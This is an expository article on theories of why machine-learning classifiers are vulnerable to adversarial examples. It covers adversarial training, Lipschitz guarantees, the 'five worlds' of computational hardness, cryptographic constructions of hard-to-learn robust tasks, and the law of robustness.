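# Computational hardness and the law of robustness as explanations of adversarial vulnerability

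## What needs explaining, and which explanations have been offered?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Researchers first found the problem in spam filters and malware detectors, and later in neural networks that label images, where the altered picture can look identical to the original. More than a decade of work on defences has reduced the weakness without removing it. Researchers published two possible explanations between 2018 and 2021. The first, computational hardness, is that a classifier that resists such changes may exist but take any learning algorithm too long to find. The second, the law of robustness, is that a model needs far more parameters (adjustable numbers) to fit noisy data smoothly than merely to fit it.

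Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled correctly, and changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture a gibbon. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the pair and gives the network's confidence as 57.7% for the panda and 99.3% for the gibbon.

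Random noise of the same size would have done little. Goodfellow and his co-authors calculated whether raising each pixel's value would raise or lower the network's error, then shifted every pixel in the direction that would raise it. The changes are tiny, but their effects add up because they all push the error in the same direction. A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Shifting each by 3% of its range in the harmful direction moves the total as far as shifting about 92 of them across their full range.

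Goodfellow and his co-authors thought that neural networks fail because they behave too much like this linear sum. They noted that a large enough network can represent functions that resist attack, but that training is not guaranteed to find one. Their account explains how an attack on a given network works, but does less to explain why training does not produce a network that resists attack, which is the question the later theories start from.

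### Robust loss and adversarial training

Any claim about robustness needs a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, and a norm, which is the way the size of that change is measured. The panda's budget of 0.007 is in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. On CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, about 3% of the range of possible pixel values.

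The robust loss of a classifier f is then the probability that some change within the budget makes it err:

robust loss = P( there is a z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε and f(x + z) ≠ y )

Here x is a random input and y is its correct label. When ε = 0, robust loss is the ordinary error rate. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5 of 100 unaltered images, and a harmful change exists for another 40. Its robust loss is 45%, even if those changes are all hard to find. A robust classifier has a robust loss close to zero. Experimenters instead report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. An attack can miss a harmful change, so robust accuracy may overstate the model's robustness.

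The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs perturbed to raise its own error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the model's parameters and L is the training loss, a smooth measure of error. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model. The algorithm alters a training image in several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the image back inside the budget if it leaves. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images.

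Adversarial training reduces vulnerability but does not eliminate it. Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step version on MNIST handwritten digits and cut the error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with the multi-step attack, Mądry and colleagues reached 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST but only 46% on CIFAR-10. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose entries run to 2024. The strongest CIFAR-10 model among them correctly classifies 75.28% of test images under attack and 93.6% of unaltered images, compared with 99.5% of unaltered images for the best undefended classifier.

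So attacks still succeed on roughly a quarter of the images, even though this is a toy problem by current standards. Some of these failures come from how the benchmark is scored. The definition above holds the label y fixed, so a change that makes a horse stop looking like a horse still counts against the classifier. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed attacked CIFAR-10 images to people in a small trial. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because about a tenth of the images no longer fit their labels. The best model is about fifteen percentage points below that estimate.

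### The Lipschitz constant

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the inner attack only approximates the maximum loss, so the training minimises a loss smaller than the true worst case. The smoothness of the model can provide a guarantee instead.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input, or equivalently the smallest L for which |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. A small constant means a smooth function. For a classifier, F is the score that determines the label, since the label itself jumps from one class to the next. Suppose a positive score means cat and a negative score means dog. If a picture scores 1 and L is 2, any change smaller than 0.5 leaves the score above zero, so the label stays cat.

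With more than two classes, the guaranteed radius depends on the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Brau and colleagues give this radius in the ℓ2 norm as the margin divided by √2·L. The factor of √2 appears because a single change to the input can lower one score and raise another at the same time.

The constant L means little without the margin, because multiplying every score by ten also multiplies L by ten but changes no decisions. A large L also doesn't prove that a model is vulnerable near real images, since L is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may be far from any real image. The guarantee covers only stability, so a model that confidently classifies a cat as a dog will make the same mistake everywhere within the guaranteed radius.

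In practice, L is hard to determine. Standard feed-forward networks have a finite L, but training does not give its value. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound, but it is usually so large that the guaranteed radius is almost zero.

### Four possibilities, then five worlds

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, set out four mutually exclusive reasons why every known classification algorithm might be vulnerable:

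1. There is no robust classifier to find.
2. There is one, but finding it takes too much training data.
3. A modest amount of data would do, but finding it takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has hit on the right algorithm yet.

Theorems support the first explanation. Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi assumed that a generator produces each image from a long list of random Gaussian numbers, and showed that no classifier can then be robust to small changes to the list. A list of 10,000 such numbers, treated as a point in space, lies at a distance of about 100 from the origin. However the space is divided between two equally likely classes, at least 95% of the points lie within a distance of 2 from the other class.

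How much this result reveals about photographs depends on the generator's Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the image can move when the list moves by 2. Bubeck and his co-authors suspected that this constant is very large for real images, which would make the theorem weak, because people seem to be robust classifiers with a low error rate. Proofs of this type also need data that spread widely through the space. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that when most of a class sits in small regions, the premises fail and theory alone does not settle whether a robust classifier exists. If those regions are also far apart, it may be reasonable to expect that one does. The human evidence seems the stronger reason to think the theorem reveals little about photographs, at least for perturbation budgets that leave the picture recognisable.

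Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues illustrated the second possibility, a shortage of data, with two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. A learner can tell the clouds apart after a single example, but needs on the order of √d examples to do so robustly. Bubeck and his co-authors gave a general limit on how many examples robust learning requires. If a robust classifier exists somewhere in a list of N candidates, a learner can test each candidate on the training data, including under attack, and keep the best. A bad candidate is very unlikely to perform well on many examples, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of N. Even 2^1000 candidates therefore require a number of examples proportional to 1,000. The result extends to continuous families of data, such as those produced by a neural generator of moderate size. A shortage of data can still reduce robustness in practice, but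 it cannot fully explain adversarial vulnerability on such families.

That argument leads to the third possibility, because testing 2^1000 candidates one by one would take longer than the age of the universe. A more efficient search might exist, but Bubeck and his co-authors constructed an artificial task for which no learning algorithm in a large class can search efficiently. People who design defences work on the assumption that the fourth possibility is true.

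A few months later, the same three researchers and Yin Tat Lee added a case missing from the list. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a robust classifier that one could write down today but never run, because classifying a single input would take too long. The example uses a pseudo-random generator, a cryptographic procedure that stretches, say, 100 random bits into 200 bits that no fast algorithm can tell from truly random ones. The classifier's task is to tell them apart. The generator can produce only 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings, so a truly random string almost certainly differs in many bits from all of them. A classifier that compares its input with every possible output is therefore accurate, even when an attacker flips a fair number of bits. But that comparison takes far too long, and any fast classifier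 does little better than guessing.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) adds the new case as the second of five possible worlds. The last column below shows what each world would mean for someone building a defence.

| World | The obstacle | What a defence builder could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No robust classifier exists | Change the task: accept a smaller budget, use another sensor, add checks outside the model |
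| 2 | Robust classifiers exist, but all are too slow to run | Much the same as in World 1, unless a very slow answer is acceptable |
| 3 | A fast robust classifier exists, but learning it takes too many examples | Collect or generate more data |
| 4 | A fast robust classifier exists and the data suffice, but training takes too long | Bring in knowledge that the examples do not supply |
| 5 | None in principle | Keep looking for a better algorithm |

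In World 4, neither more examples of the same kind nor any realistic increase in computing power helps. In the artificial tasks that theorists have built, whoever set the task holds a secret key that makes a fast robust classifier easy to write down, but a learner cannot work out the key from the examples in any reasonable time. A defender in this world would do better to build in what people already know about the problem than to train for longer.

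The five worlds are categories of tasks, so spam filtering could belong to one and photograph classification to another. A history of broken defences isn't enough to tell which world a task belongs to, because attackers would have been winning in any of the five. But a single fast robust classifier, trained in reasonable time on the data at hand, would place its task in World 5.

Degwekar and colleagues also warn that the division is coarse. "Fast" here means polynomial time, a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, and a task can meet that standard and still be infeasible in practice. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that bringing current methods up to human level on CIFAR-10 would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. A theorist could still classify this as World 5, although in practice it would be little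 different from World 4.

### Where the law of robustness fits

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that for a broad class of data, a model needs on the order of n·d parameters to fit n noisy examples in d dimensions with a small Lipschitz constant, though about n parameters are enough to fit them at all. This law of robustness limits which functions a model of a given size can represent, rather than adding a sixth world. If a network is too small, it cannot represent the smooth fit, so no algorithm can find that fit within it. For that network the situation resembles World 1, except that building a bigger network is a remedy.

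The law of robustness does not determine how hard a smooth fit is to find once the network is big enough. The two theories can therefore both be true, and a defender might add all the extra parameters and still face an intractable search. Bubeck and Sellke raised the more hopeful possibility, which they labelled highly speculative, that robust models for ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs, are missing only because nobody has yet trained a large enough network for robustness. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues had already found that their networks needed far more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify unaltered images. The law would lead one to expect this result, while the computational theory makes no prediction about network size.

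## Can a robust classifier exist and still be too hard to learn?

A robust classifier can exist and still be too hard to learn, at least in tasks that theorists have built to show this. Most of these tasks contain two signals of an input's label. One is a secret pattern that separates the two classes widely, so anyone who knows it can classify inputs robustly. The other is a fragile clue that lets an ordinary learner reach full accuracy on unaltered inputs without finding the pattern. When an attacker destroys the clue, only the secret pattern remains, and no efficient algorithm can learn it from the examples.

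### Why a modest number of examples is enough

A task of this kind belongs in World 4 only if the obstacle is something other than a shortage of data. Bubeck and colleagues ruled out such a shortage by proving that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of candidate classifiers. In the simplest case, one candidate makes no errors under attack, so the learner can discard any candidate that an attack fools on even one of n training examples. A candidate with a robust loss above 1% survives all n examples with probability at most 0.99^n, so the chance that any such candidate survives is at most N × 0.99^n. With 2^1000 candidates, 70,000 examples bring this chance below 1 in 10,000.

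The full theorem also covers lists on which even the best candidate makes some errors. If its robust loss is δ, and the learner will accept a loss of δ + δ′, then the number of examples needed is of the order of

(δ + δ′) / δ′² × log N

To extend the result to continuous families of data, Bubeck and colleagues covered them with a finite grid. Two data distributions count as neighbours on this grid if one can be turned into the other by moving a small share of the inputs any distance and the rest only slightly. For data from a neural generator with m weights in ℓ layers, the logarithm of the grid's size is at most about m × ℓ, up to a logarithmic factor. The extended result holds for a slightly smaller perturbation budget than the original.

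The theorem depends on how one defines an error. The definition of robust loss used so far compares the classifier's answer with the label of the original input. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, prefer to compare it with the true label of the altered input. Under that definition, even unlimited data can be insufficient. Suppose the true label of a bit string is either its first bit or its second bit, and in the data those two bits always agree. No number of examples can distinguish the two rules, but an attacker who flips one of the bits makes them disagree. Whatever classifier the learner picks, its robust loss is at least 50% under one of the two rules. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the data distribution, this problem arises for every nontrivial class of rules, even if the attacker can flip only one bit.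 Under the original definition, no robust classifier exists for this example, so the theorem of Bubeck and colleagues doesn't apply to it.

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) have since proved that, under that original definition, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case over data distributions, up to a constant factor. Their methods repeatedly call a routine that finds the candidate with the fewest errors under attack on the training set. The results don't bound that routine's running time, which is the source of difficulty in the tasks below.

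### Learning from averages

No one yet knows how to prove that a learning problem has no fast algorithm. Hardness results for learning therefore rest on the presumed difficulty of some other computational problem, as Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. The alternative is to prove hardness without such an assumption, but only for a restricted class of algorithms. Bubeck and colleagues did this in their first paper, using the statistical query (SQ) model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s.

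An algorithm in the SQ model receives averages over each class instead of individual examples. It submits a query, a function that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over each class, with an error of up to τ. For instance, it could request the average brightness of one pixel among pictures of cats. An algorithm that makes T queries with error τ could get the same information from roughly T/τ² examples, so replacing a single reply accurate to 0.01 would take about 10,000 examples.

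The restriction is fairly mild. Logistic regression and support vector machines fit the model, and so does stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, because a gradient is an average over the data. The best-known exception is Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations. It quickly solves certain systems of equations over finite fields for which any SQ algorithm would need exponentially many queries. Bubeck and colleagues knew of no other kind of problem with such a gap.

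### Two classes that look alike on average

The two classes must have nearly the same averages, so that every SQ algorithm fails, while still lying far apart. Bubeck and colleagues started with distributions on a line. The moments of such a distribution are the averages of t, t², t³ and so on. Two very different distributions can share many moments.

For example, let distribution A take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability. Let distribution B take the value 0 with probability 2/3, and the values −√3 and √3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have an average of 0, an average square of 1 and an average cube of 0, as does the standard Gaussian. A learner that uses only these three averages cannot tell A from B, even though every value of A is at least 0.73 away from every value of B. A learner that also uses the average fourth power can, since it is 1 for A and 3 for B.

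Adding spikes makes A and B harder to tell apart. The values above are the zeros of two consecutive Hermite polynomials, a standard family linked to the Gaussian. If A has m spikes and B has m + 1, placed at the zeros of higher-degree Hermite polynomials and suitably weighted, both distributions match at least the first m moments of the Gaussian. The spikes of A are still separated from those of B by a distance of order 1/√m. Bubeck and colleagues then blurred each spike slightly, so that both distributions have smooth densities but barely overlap.

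This pattern is then hidden in a space of d dimensions, along k perpendicular secret directions picked at random. Along each secret direction, inputs from class 0 follow A and inputs from class 1 follow B. Along every other direction, both classes follow the ordinary Gaussian. Someone who knows the secret directions can classify an input by measuring it along them and checking which set of spikes it lies near. The small gaps along the k directions add up to a total distance of order √(k/m), which makes this classifier robust.

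Without the directions, an SQ algorithm learns almost nothing from each query. The proof considers an enormous collection of possible secret subspaces, any two of which are nearly perpendicular. It measures how much two of the resulting distributions, with densities P₁ and P₂, overlap in the way they depart from the Gaussian density P:

χ = ∫ P₁(x) P₂(x) / P(x) dx − 1

Bubeck and colleagues expanded this quantity in powers of the overlap between the two subspaces, which is at most d^(−0.49). Because the moments match, every term up to order m vanishes, and the remainder is roughly d^(−cm) for some positive constant c. Each query can therefore detect the pattern for only a tiny fraction of the subspaces in the collection. For the rest, the reply that pure Gaussian noise would produce is within the permitted error. Since each query eliminates only that tiny fraction, the algorithm needs an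 exponential number of queries.

At this stage of the construction, nobody can learn even an ordinary classifier efficiently. Bubeck and colleagues therefore added one more coordinate, equal to 0 for class 0 and to a small number ρ for class 1. A linear classifier can determine the label from this coordinate, and standard methods learn that classifier in polynomial time. An attacker who can change the input by more than ρ can overwrite the extra coordinate, so a robust learner still has to solve the original problem.

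The complete result is that about d examples contain enough information to identify a robust classifier, but an SQ algorithm needs at least 2^(d^c) queries to learn one, for some constant c > 0. The bound holds even if the replies are more precise than any realistic data set could supply. But the proof does not give a useful value for c, so we can't calculate the bound for, say, an image with 3,072 values. The classifier's robustness is also modest. It can grow almost as fast as √(log d), while a typical input has a length of about √d. In a million dimensions, these are about 4 and 1,000.

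The SQ bound does not rule out some other kind of algorithm finding the directions. Bubeck and colleagues believed that their task was hard for any algorithm, but could not prove it. In *Continuous LWE* (2020), Bruna, Regev and colleagues gave strong evidence using a close variant, in which the data lie in evenly spaced layers along the secret direction, like a stack of thin pancakes. They proved that an efficient algorithm for telling these data from a plain Gaussian would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. According to *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024), Gupte and co-authors later derived the same hardness from learning with errors, the assumption behind many encryption schemes.

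With a single secret direction, the proof holds only if the pancakes are at most about 1/√d apart. Bruna and colleagues showed that using more secret directions allows a wider gap, up to a constant distance when the number of directions is proportional to d. The pancakes also need some thickness, because a fast algorithm exists for the version without noise.

These tasks require data that are slightly non-Gaussian. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) points out that efficient algorithms can learn any class of adversarially robust functions if the training data are exactly Gaussian. The learned classifier need not be robust, however, and the paper raises the question of whether some robust classes can be learned efficiently only through fragile classifiers.

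### A key made from two primes

In their second paper, with Yin Tat Lee, Bubeck and colleagues replaced the restriction to SQ algorithms with a cryptographic assumption, so the result covers every polynomial-time learner. They returned to the problem of telling a pseudo-random generator's output from truly random bits, but chose a generator with a trapdoor, a secret key that makes the problem easy.

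They used the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, published in 1986. It starts with two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as 7 and 11, whose product is 77. Arithmetic "modulo 77" keeps only the remainder after division by 77. The number 4 has four square roots modulo 77, including 9, because 9² = 81 leaves a remainder of 4. Of these four roots, only 9 is itself a square modulo 77, so the generator moves from 4 to 9. It chooses the next roots by the same rule, moving to 25 and then 16. It outputs 1 for each odd number and 0 for each even one, so these three steps produce the bits 1, 1, 0.

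Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can find these roots quickly by working with each prime separately and combining the results. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, no known method lets an ordinary computer find the roots in reasonable time without the factors. The generator's security depends on the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is roughly that no efficient algorithm can tell which numbers are squares modulo N without the factors.

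In the classification task, each input from one class is a seed, or starting value, followed by the bits the generator produces from it. Inputs from the other class are random strings of the same length. A classifier that has the factors can rerun the generator from the seed and compare the bits, but no efficient learner without them can do much better than guessing. In principle, the number of examples needed to identify the key is only on the order of the key's length in bits. Bubeck and colleagues again added a coordinate that reveals the label, which makes ordinary learning easy.

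They stated that the task has a classifier that is both efficient and maximally robust, meaning it withstands changes comparable in size to the inputs themselves. Degwekar and colleagues noticed that the argument establishes these two properties for different classifiers. The maximally robust classifier compares an input with every possible output of the generator, which takes exponential time. The efficient one uses the key, which only helps to check an intact string. If the attacker flips one bit of the seed, the generator produces a different sequence and the check fails.

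The efficient classifier can overcome this by undoing every possible change and checking each result. For a string of 1,000 bits with one flipped bit, that takes about 1,000 checks. With five flipped bits it takes about 8 trillion, and with 50 it takes about 10^85. So the method runs in polynomial time only if the number of flipped bits stays constant as the strings grow. Whether the factors allow a better method is related to open questions in computational number theory.

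### An error-correcting code repairs the construction

Degwekar and colleagues solved the problem by encoding the secret with an error-correcting code. Such a code adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some of the bits have changed.

The secret in the new task is a pseudorandom function F_k, which uses a key k to turn a string x into a single bit. F_k is quick to compute with the key, but without the key no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from coin flips, even after seeing the outputs for many strings. Cryptographers can build such a function from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. The existence of one-way functions is the minimal assumption of cryptography, so the new task needs a weaker assumption than quadratic residuosity.

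For each input, nature draws a random string x and produces one of the following:

- class 0: the bit 0, followed by Encode(x, F_k(x))
- class 1: the bit 1, followed by Encode(x, 1 − F_k(x))

The first bit reveals the label, so an ordinary learner needs only that bit. The robust classifier ignores it, decodes the rest to recover x and the bit that follows x, and uses the key to compute F_k(x). It answers class 0 if F_k(x) matches the recovered bit and class 1 otherwise. With the code that Degwekar and colleagues chose, this works even if the attacker flips an eighth of the coded bits, and better codes raise that fraction towards a quarter.

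### A worked example with 29 bits

In a small example, x has three bits and the key is 10011100. The key lists the values of F for x = 000, 001, 010 through 111, so F(101) is the sixth bit, 1. The code repeats each bit seven times, and the decoder takes a majority vote. An attacker would have to flip four copies of the same bit to change the result, so the decoder withstands any three flips.

Suppose the sampled x is 101 and the class is 1. The bit after x is then 1 − F(101) = 0, and the message to encode is 1010. With the label bit in front, the input has 29 bits. An attacker who can flip up to three bits changes the label bit to 0 and flips two bits in the coded part.

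| | Label bit | First bit of x | Second bit of x | Third bit of x | Final bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1 | 1111111 | 0000000 | 1111111 | 0000000 |
| After the attack | 0 | 1111111 | 0010000 | 1111111 | 0100000 |
| After the majority vote | ignored | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A classifier that reads the label bit now wrongly outputs class 0. The classifier with the key recovers x = 101 and a final bit of 0. It looks up F(101) = 1, which differs from the final bit, so it correctly outputs class 1.

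Now consider a learner without the key. It may well have worked out the repetition code from the examples, so it too can recover 1010. It also knows F for every x in its training set, because an unaltered example shows both the label and the final bit. Suppose the training set contained every value of x except 101. Two keys fit all of the examples:

- 10011100, which gives F(101) = 1 and makes the input class 1
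- 10011000, which gives F(101) = 0 and makes the input class 0

If the key was chosen at random, both are equally likely, so the learner can only guess. Overwriting the label bit was enough to cause this, without the two flips in the coded part. The code guarantees that the classifier with the key still classifies correctly whatever else the attacker does.

With only eight possible values of x, a learner would soon see them all. In a realistic version, x and the key might each have 128 bits. A million training examples would then cover about 3 in 10^33 of the possible values of x, so practically every test input would contain a new one.

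A 128-bit key is far too short to specify each value of F independently, so here the examples do determine the answer. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, and 200 examples would almost certainly leave only the right one. The theorem about small samples applies here, with 2^128 candidates. But finding the right key by trying every key would take about 10 trillion years at a billion billion keys per second, and a much faster method would break the pseudorandom function.

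The repetition code tolerates a smaller fraction of flipped bits as messages grow. For a 129-bit message, it guarantees correct decoding only if the attacker flips fewer than about 1 in 258 of the coded bits. The code in the actual construction tolerates 1 in 8 at any message length.

### One attacker against every learner

In this example the attacker did not need to know anything about the classifier. Degwekar and colleagues made this part of their definition of hardness. A robust classifier is hard to learn, in their sense, if there is a single efficient attacker P such that for every efficient learner, the resulting classifier R satisfies

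P( R(P(x)) = b ) ≤ 1/2 + a negligible amount

where the P on the outside stands for probability, x is a random input and b is its class. The attacker must therefore be efficient, and it must be universal, meaning that the same attacker works against every learner.

Robust loss has neither requirement, since it counts even changes that nobody could find. Degwekar and colleagues considered that unsatisfactory, because a task could have a high robust loss and still be safe in practice if no efficient attacker could find those changes, a situation known as computational robustness. They excluded such tasks by requiring an efficient attacker.

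Practical attacks fall far short of universality. The attack on the panda picture, for example, used one particular network's error to decide how to change each pixel. A weaker definition would let the attacker query the classifier and tailor its changes to it. For any fixed time limit T, this definition still gives a single attacker that works against all classifiers running within T, but the attacker's running time grows with T. Requiring universality makes the existence of hard tasks a stronger result, but it also narrows the converse theorem of Degwekar and colleagues, whose proof derives one-way functions only from hard tasks with a universal attacker.

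### When the perturbation itself creates the difficulty

One could object that the coded task is learnable only because each input contains a bit that gives away the label. Without that bit, nobody could learn the task efficiently, even without an attacker. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that the hardness comes from the pseudorandom function and not from the perturbations, so they built another task with no label bit, based on the problem of learning parity with noise.

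This task also uses a code, but a random one. A codeword is a string of 8n bits that passes 2n parity checks. Each check selects some of the positions and requires an even number of ones among them. Class 0 consists of codewords, and class 1 of codewords with every bit flipped. From enough unaltered examples, a learner can work out the whole code by Gaussian elimination. It can then classify new strings perfectly and generate fresh examples of both classes, which is impossible in the task with the pseudorandom function.

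A few random flips make this method fail, because the checks that the learner can find typically involve about half of the positions. If the attacker flips 20 bits at random, about ten of them fall within any given check, and that number is almost equally likely to be odd or even. The learning parity with noise assumption implies that no efficient algorithm can do better than chance on these altered strings.

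The key to this task is a hidden set of n sparse checks, each involving a small, odd number of positions. An unaltered codeword passes every check, while a codeword with every bit flipped fails them all, because flipping an odd number of bits changes whether the count of ones is odd or even. A few flipped bits can affect only a minority of the checks, so a majority vote still reveals the class.

With n = 3,600, for instance, an input has 28,800 bits and each sparse check involves 19 of them. No position appears in more than 19 checks, except with negligible probability. An attacker who flips 60 bits can therefore change the outcome of at most 60 × 19 = 1,140 checks out of 3,600, which is less than a third. (These numbers are for illustration, and a secure version would need a larger n.)

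Degwekar and colleagues argue that this task looks more natural than the one with the pseudorandom function, because mathematicians studied decoding noisy codewords long before anyone asked about robust classifiers. But it needs a more specific assumption than the existence of one-way functions, and its efficient classifier withstands only about √n flips, a share of the input that shrinks as n grows.

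### Tasks with no fast robust classifier

Small changes to these constructions move them from World 4 to World 2, where robust classifiers exist but are all too slow to run. In the coded task, Degwekar and colleagues replaced the pseudorandom function with a function g that no efficient algorithm can compute noticeably better than by guessing, with or without a key. The label bit still makes ordinary classification trivial. Once the attacker erases it, a classifier has to compute g(x), which takes a great deal of time.

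This result requires no cryptographic assumption, because a function chosen at random is almost certain to be hard enough. However, producing the examples then requires computing g as well. A one-way permutation, which is a one-way function that reorders the strings of a given length, avoids this problem but requires a cryptographic assumption. Each example is made by picking a string z and encoding the permuted string together with one bit of information about z. Both are easy to compute from z, but a classifier that receives only the permuted string would have to work backwards to find the bit.

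The parity task can fall in World 4 or World 2, depending only on how many bits the attacker may flip. With about √n flips, the sparse checks give a fast robust classifier that nobody can learn efficiently, which is World 4. If the attacker may flip a fixed share of the bits, the sparse checks no longer help. Degwekar and colleagues assume that no other shortcut would help either, even one that took unlimited time to prepare, and under that assumption the task is in World 2.

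### A shorter proof from ordinary hardness

The label bit also gives a very short proof that robust learning can be hard. Gourdeau and colleagues start from any problem that is hard under the ordinary standard of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires an efficient algorithm to output, with high probability, a classifier with a small error rate. Servedio notes that the algorithm must do this for every rule in a given class and every distribution of the inputs, but Gourdeau and colleagues also allow problems that restrict the distributions.

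Take such a problem on bit strings. Repeat every bit 2k + 1 times, as in the worked example, and append the correct label as a final bit. The new problem is easy to learn without an attacker, since the last bit is the answer. Now suppose that some efficient algorithm could learn it robustly against k flips. That algorithm would also solve the original problem:

1. Take ordinary labelled examples, repeat their bits and append their labels.
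2. Run the robust learning algorithm on the result to obtain a classifier.
3. To classify a new string, repeat its bits, append a random final bit and apply the classifier.

The random final bit is wrong half the time, but a robust classifier still gives the right answer because only one bit has been flipped. If robust learning of the new problem were easy, the original problem would be easy to learn too, which contradicts the assumption that it is hard. Robust learning of the new problem must therefore be hard. The argument works under both definitions of an error, and the number of examples that suffice in principle does not depend on k.

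This proof assumes only that some problem is hard to learn. If one-way functions exist, then such a problem exists, but theorists do not expect the converse to hold, so the assumption is slightly weaker than the one behind the coded task. The conclusion is also weaker, because hardness in the PAC sense means only that every efficient learner fails for some rule and some permitted distribution of inputs, and those cases might be rare. With a pseudorandom function, every efficient learner does little better than guessing for nearly every key.

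## Do these hard tasks resemble anything real models learn?

Each of the hard tasks is built around a secret chosen by a theorist: a set of directions, a pair of primes or a key. Photographs have no such planted secret, so the proofs do not show that they are hard to classify robustly. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged this in their first paper, calling hardness for natural distributions the most important question for their thesis. They expected it to be difficult, because researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images would look like.

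Hardness of learning makes sense only for a family of tasks. If a single, fixed task has a fast robust classifier, it also has a fast learner: the program that ignores the examples and outputs that classifier. The coded task avoids this problem because its key is random, and no program of reasonable size can contain a classifier for every key. To prove a similar theorem about photographs, a theorist would have to define a family of possible visual worlds that includes ours and show that every efficient learner fails on most of them. The result would depend on the choice of family.

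### From a hard task to a one-way function

Degwekar and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, by working out what else would have to be true if a hard task existed. They proved that one-way functions would then exist. The theorem concerns a task with two classes and has two main premises:

- Some robust classifier has a robust loss of at most 10% on each class.
- A single efficient attacker holds every efficiently learned classifier to an accuracy of at most 60%.

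The proof lets this attacker alter every input and compares the two altered classes.

1. The altered classes are statistically far apart. The robust classifier answers "class 1" for at least 90% of the altered inputs from class 1 and at most 10% of those from class 0, a gap of at least 80 percentage points.
2. No efficient algorithm can tell them apart well. An algorithm with an accuracy of 60% has a gap of only 20 points, and a larger gap would contradict the second premise.
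3. A standard result in cryptography turns any such pair of distributions into a one-way function, provided that some efficient procedure can produce samples from both.

In the coded task, the one-way function takes as input every random choice behind 200 training examples and one test example, including the key. It outputs the 200 labelled examples and the test example after the attacker has overwritten its label bit. The function is easy to compute. Anyone who could invert it efficiently would almost certainly recover the right key and could then classify the attacked test example. No efficient learner can do that, so the function must be hard to invert.

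The World 2 task built on a function too hard to compute yields no one-way function because it fails the condition about producing samples. That condition seems reasonable for photographs. The robust classifier does not have to be fast, since the proof uses it only to show that the altered classes differ.

Degwekar and colleagues describe the theorem as a win-win result, because either people can learn robust classifiers efficiently or the failure gives them new cryptography. Some tasks would give a weak form of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can read it. To encrypt a bit, the sender generates a fresh input from the class with that label and runs the attacker on it. The recipient decrypts with the robust classifier. This requires a learner that can generate fresh inputs, as in the parity task, and a way to create the task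 together with its robust classifier. Degwekar and colleagues note that creating the two together may not be possible when the task comes from nature.

### How strong is the case for optimism?

Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if public-key encryption, or even one-way functions, arose from natural tasks such as classifying images. They therefore suggested that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can find one, but nobody has discovered the algorithm yet. That would put natural tasks in World 5.

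Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, but it would be surprising to find one in a collection of photographs. If the encryption scheme used photographs, the sender would generate a picture of a cat or a dog and let the attacker alter it, and the recipient would decrypt it by looking at it. Any person could then solve a picture puzzle that no efficiently trained computer could. Anyone who expects machines to match human vision should find that implausible. However, human vision is weaker evidence about learning from labelled photographs, because evolution also shaped it.

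The theorem only partly supports the optimistic view, because it applies only to tasks with a universal attacker. Every efficiently trained image model could therefore remain vulnerable to an attack tailored to it, and the existence of cryptography would not follow.

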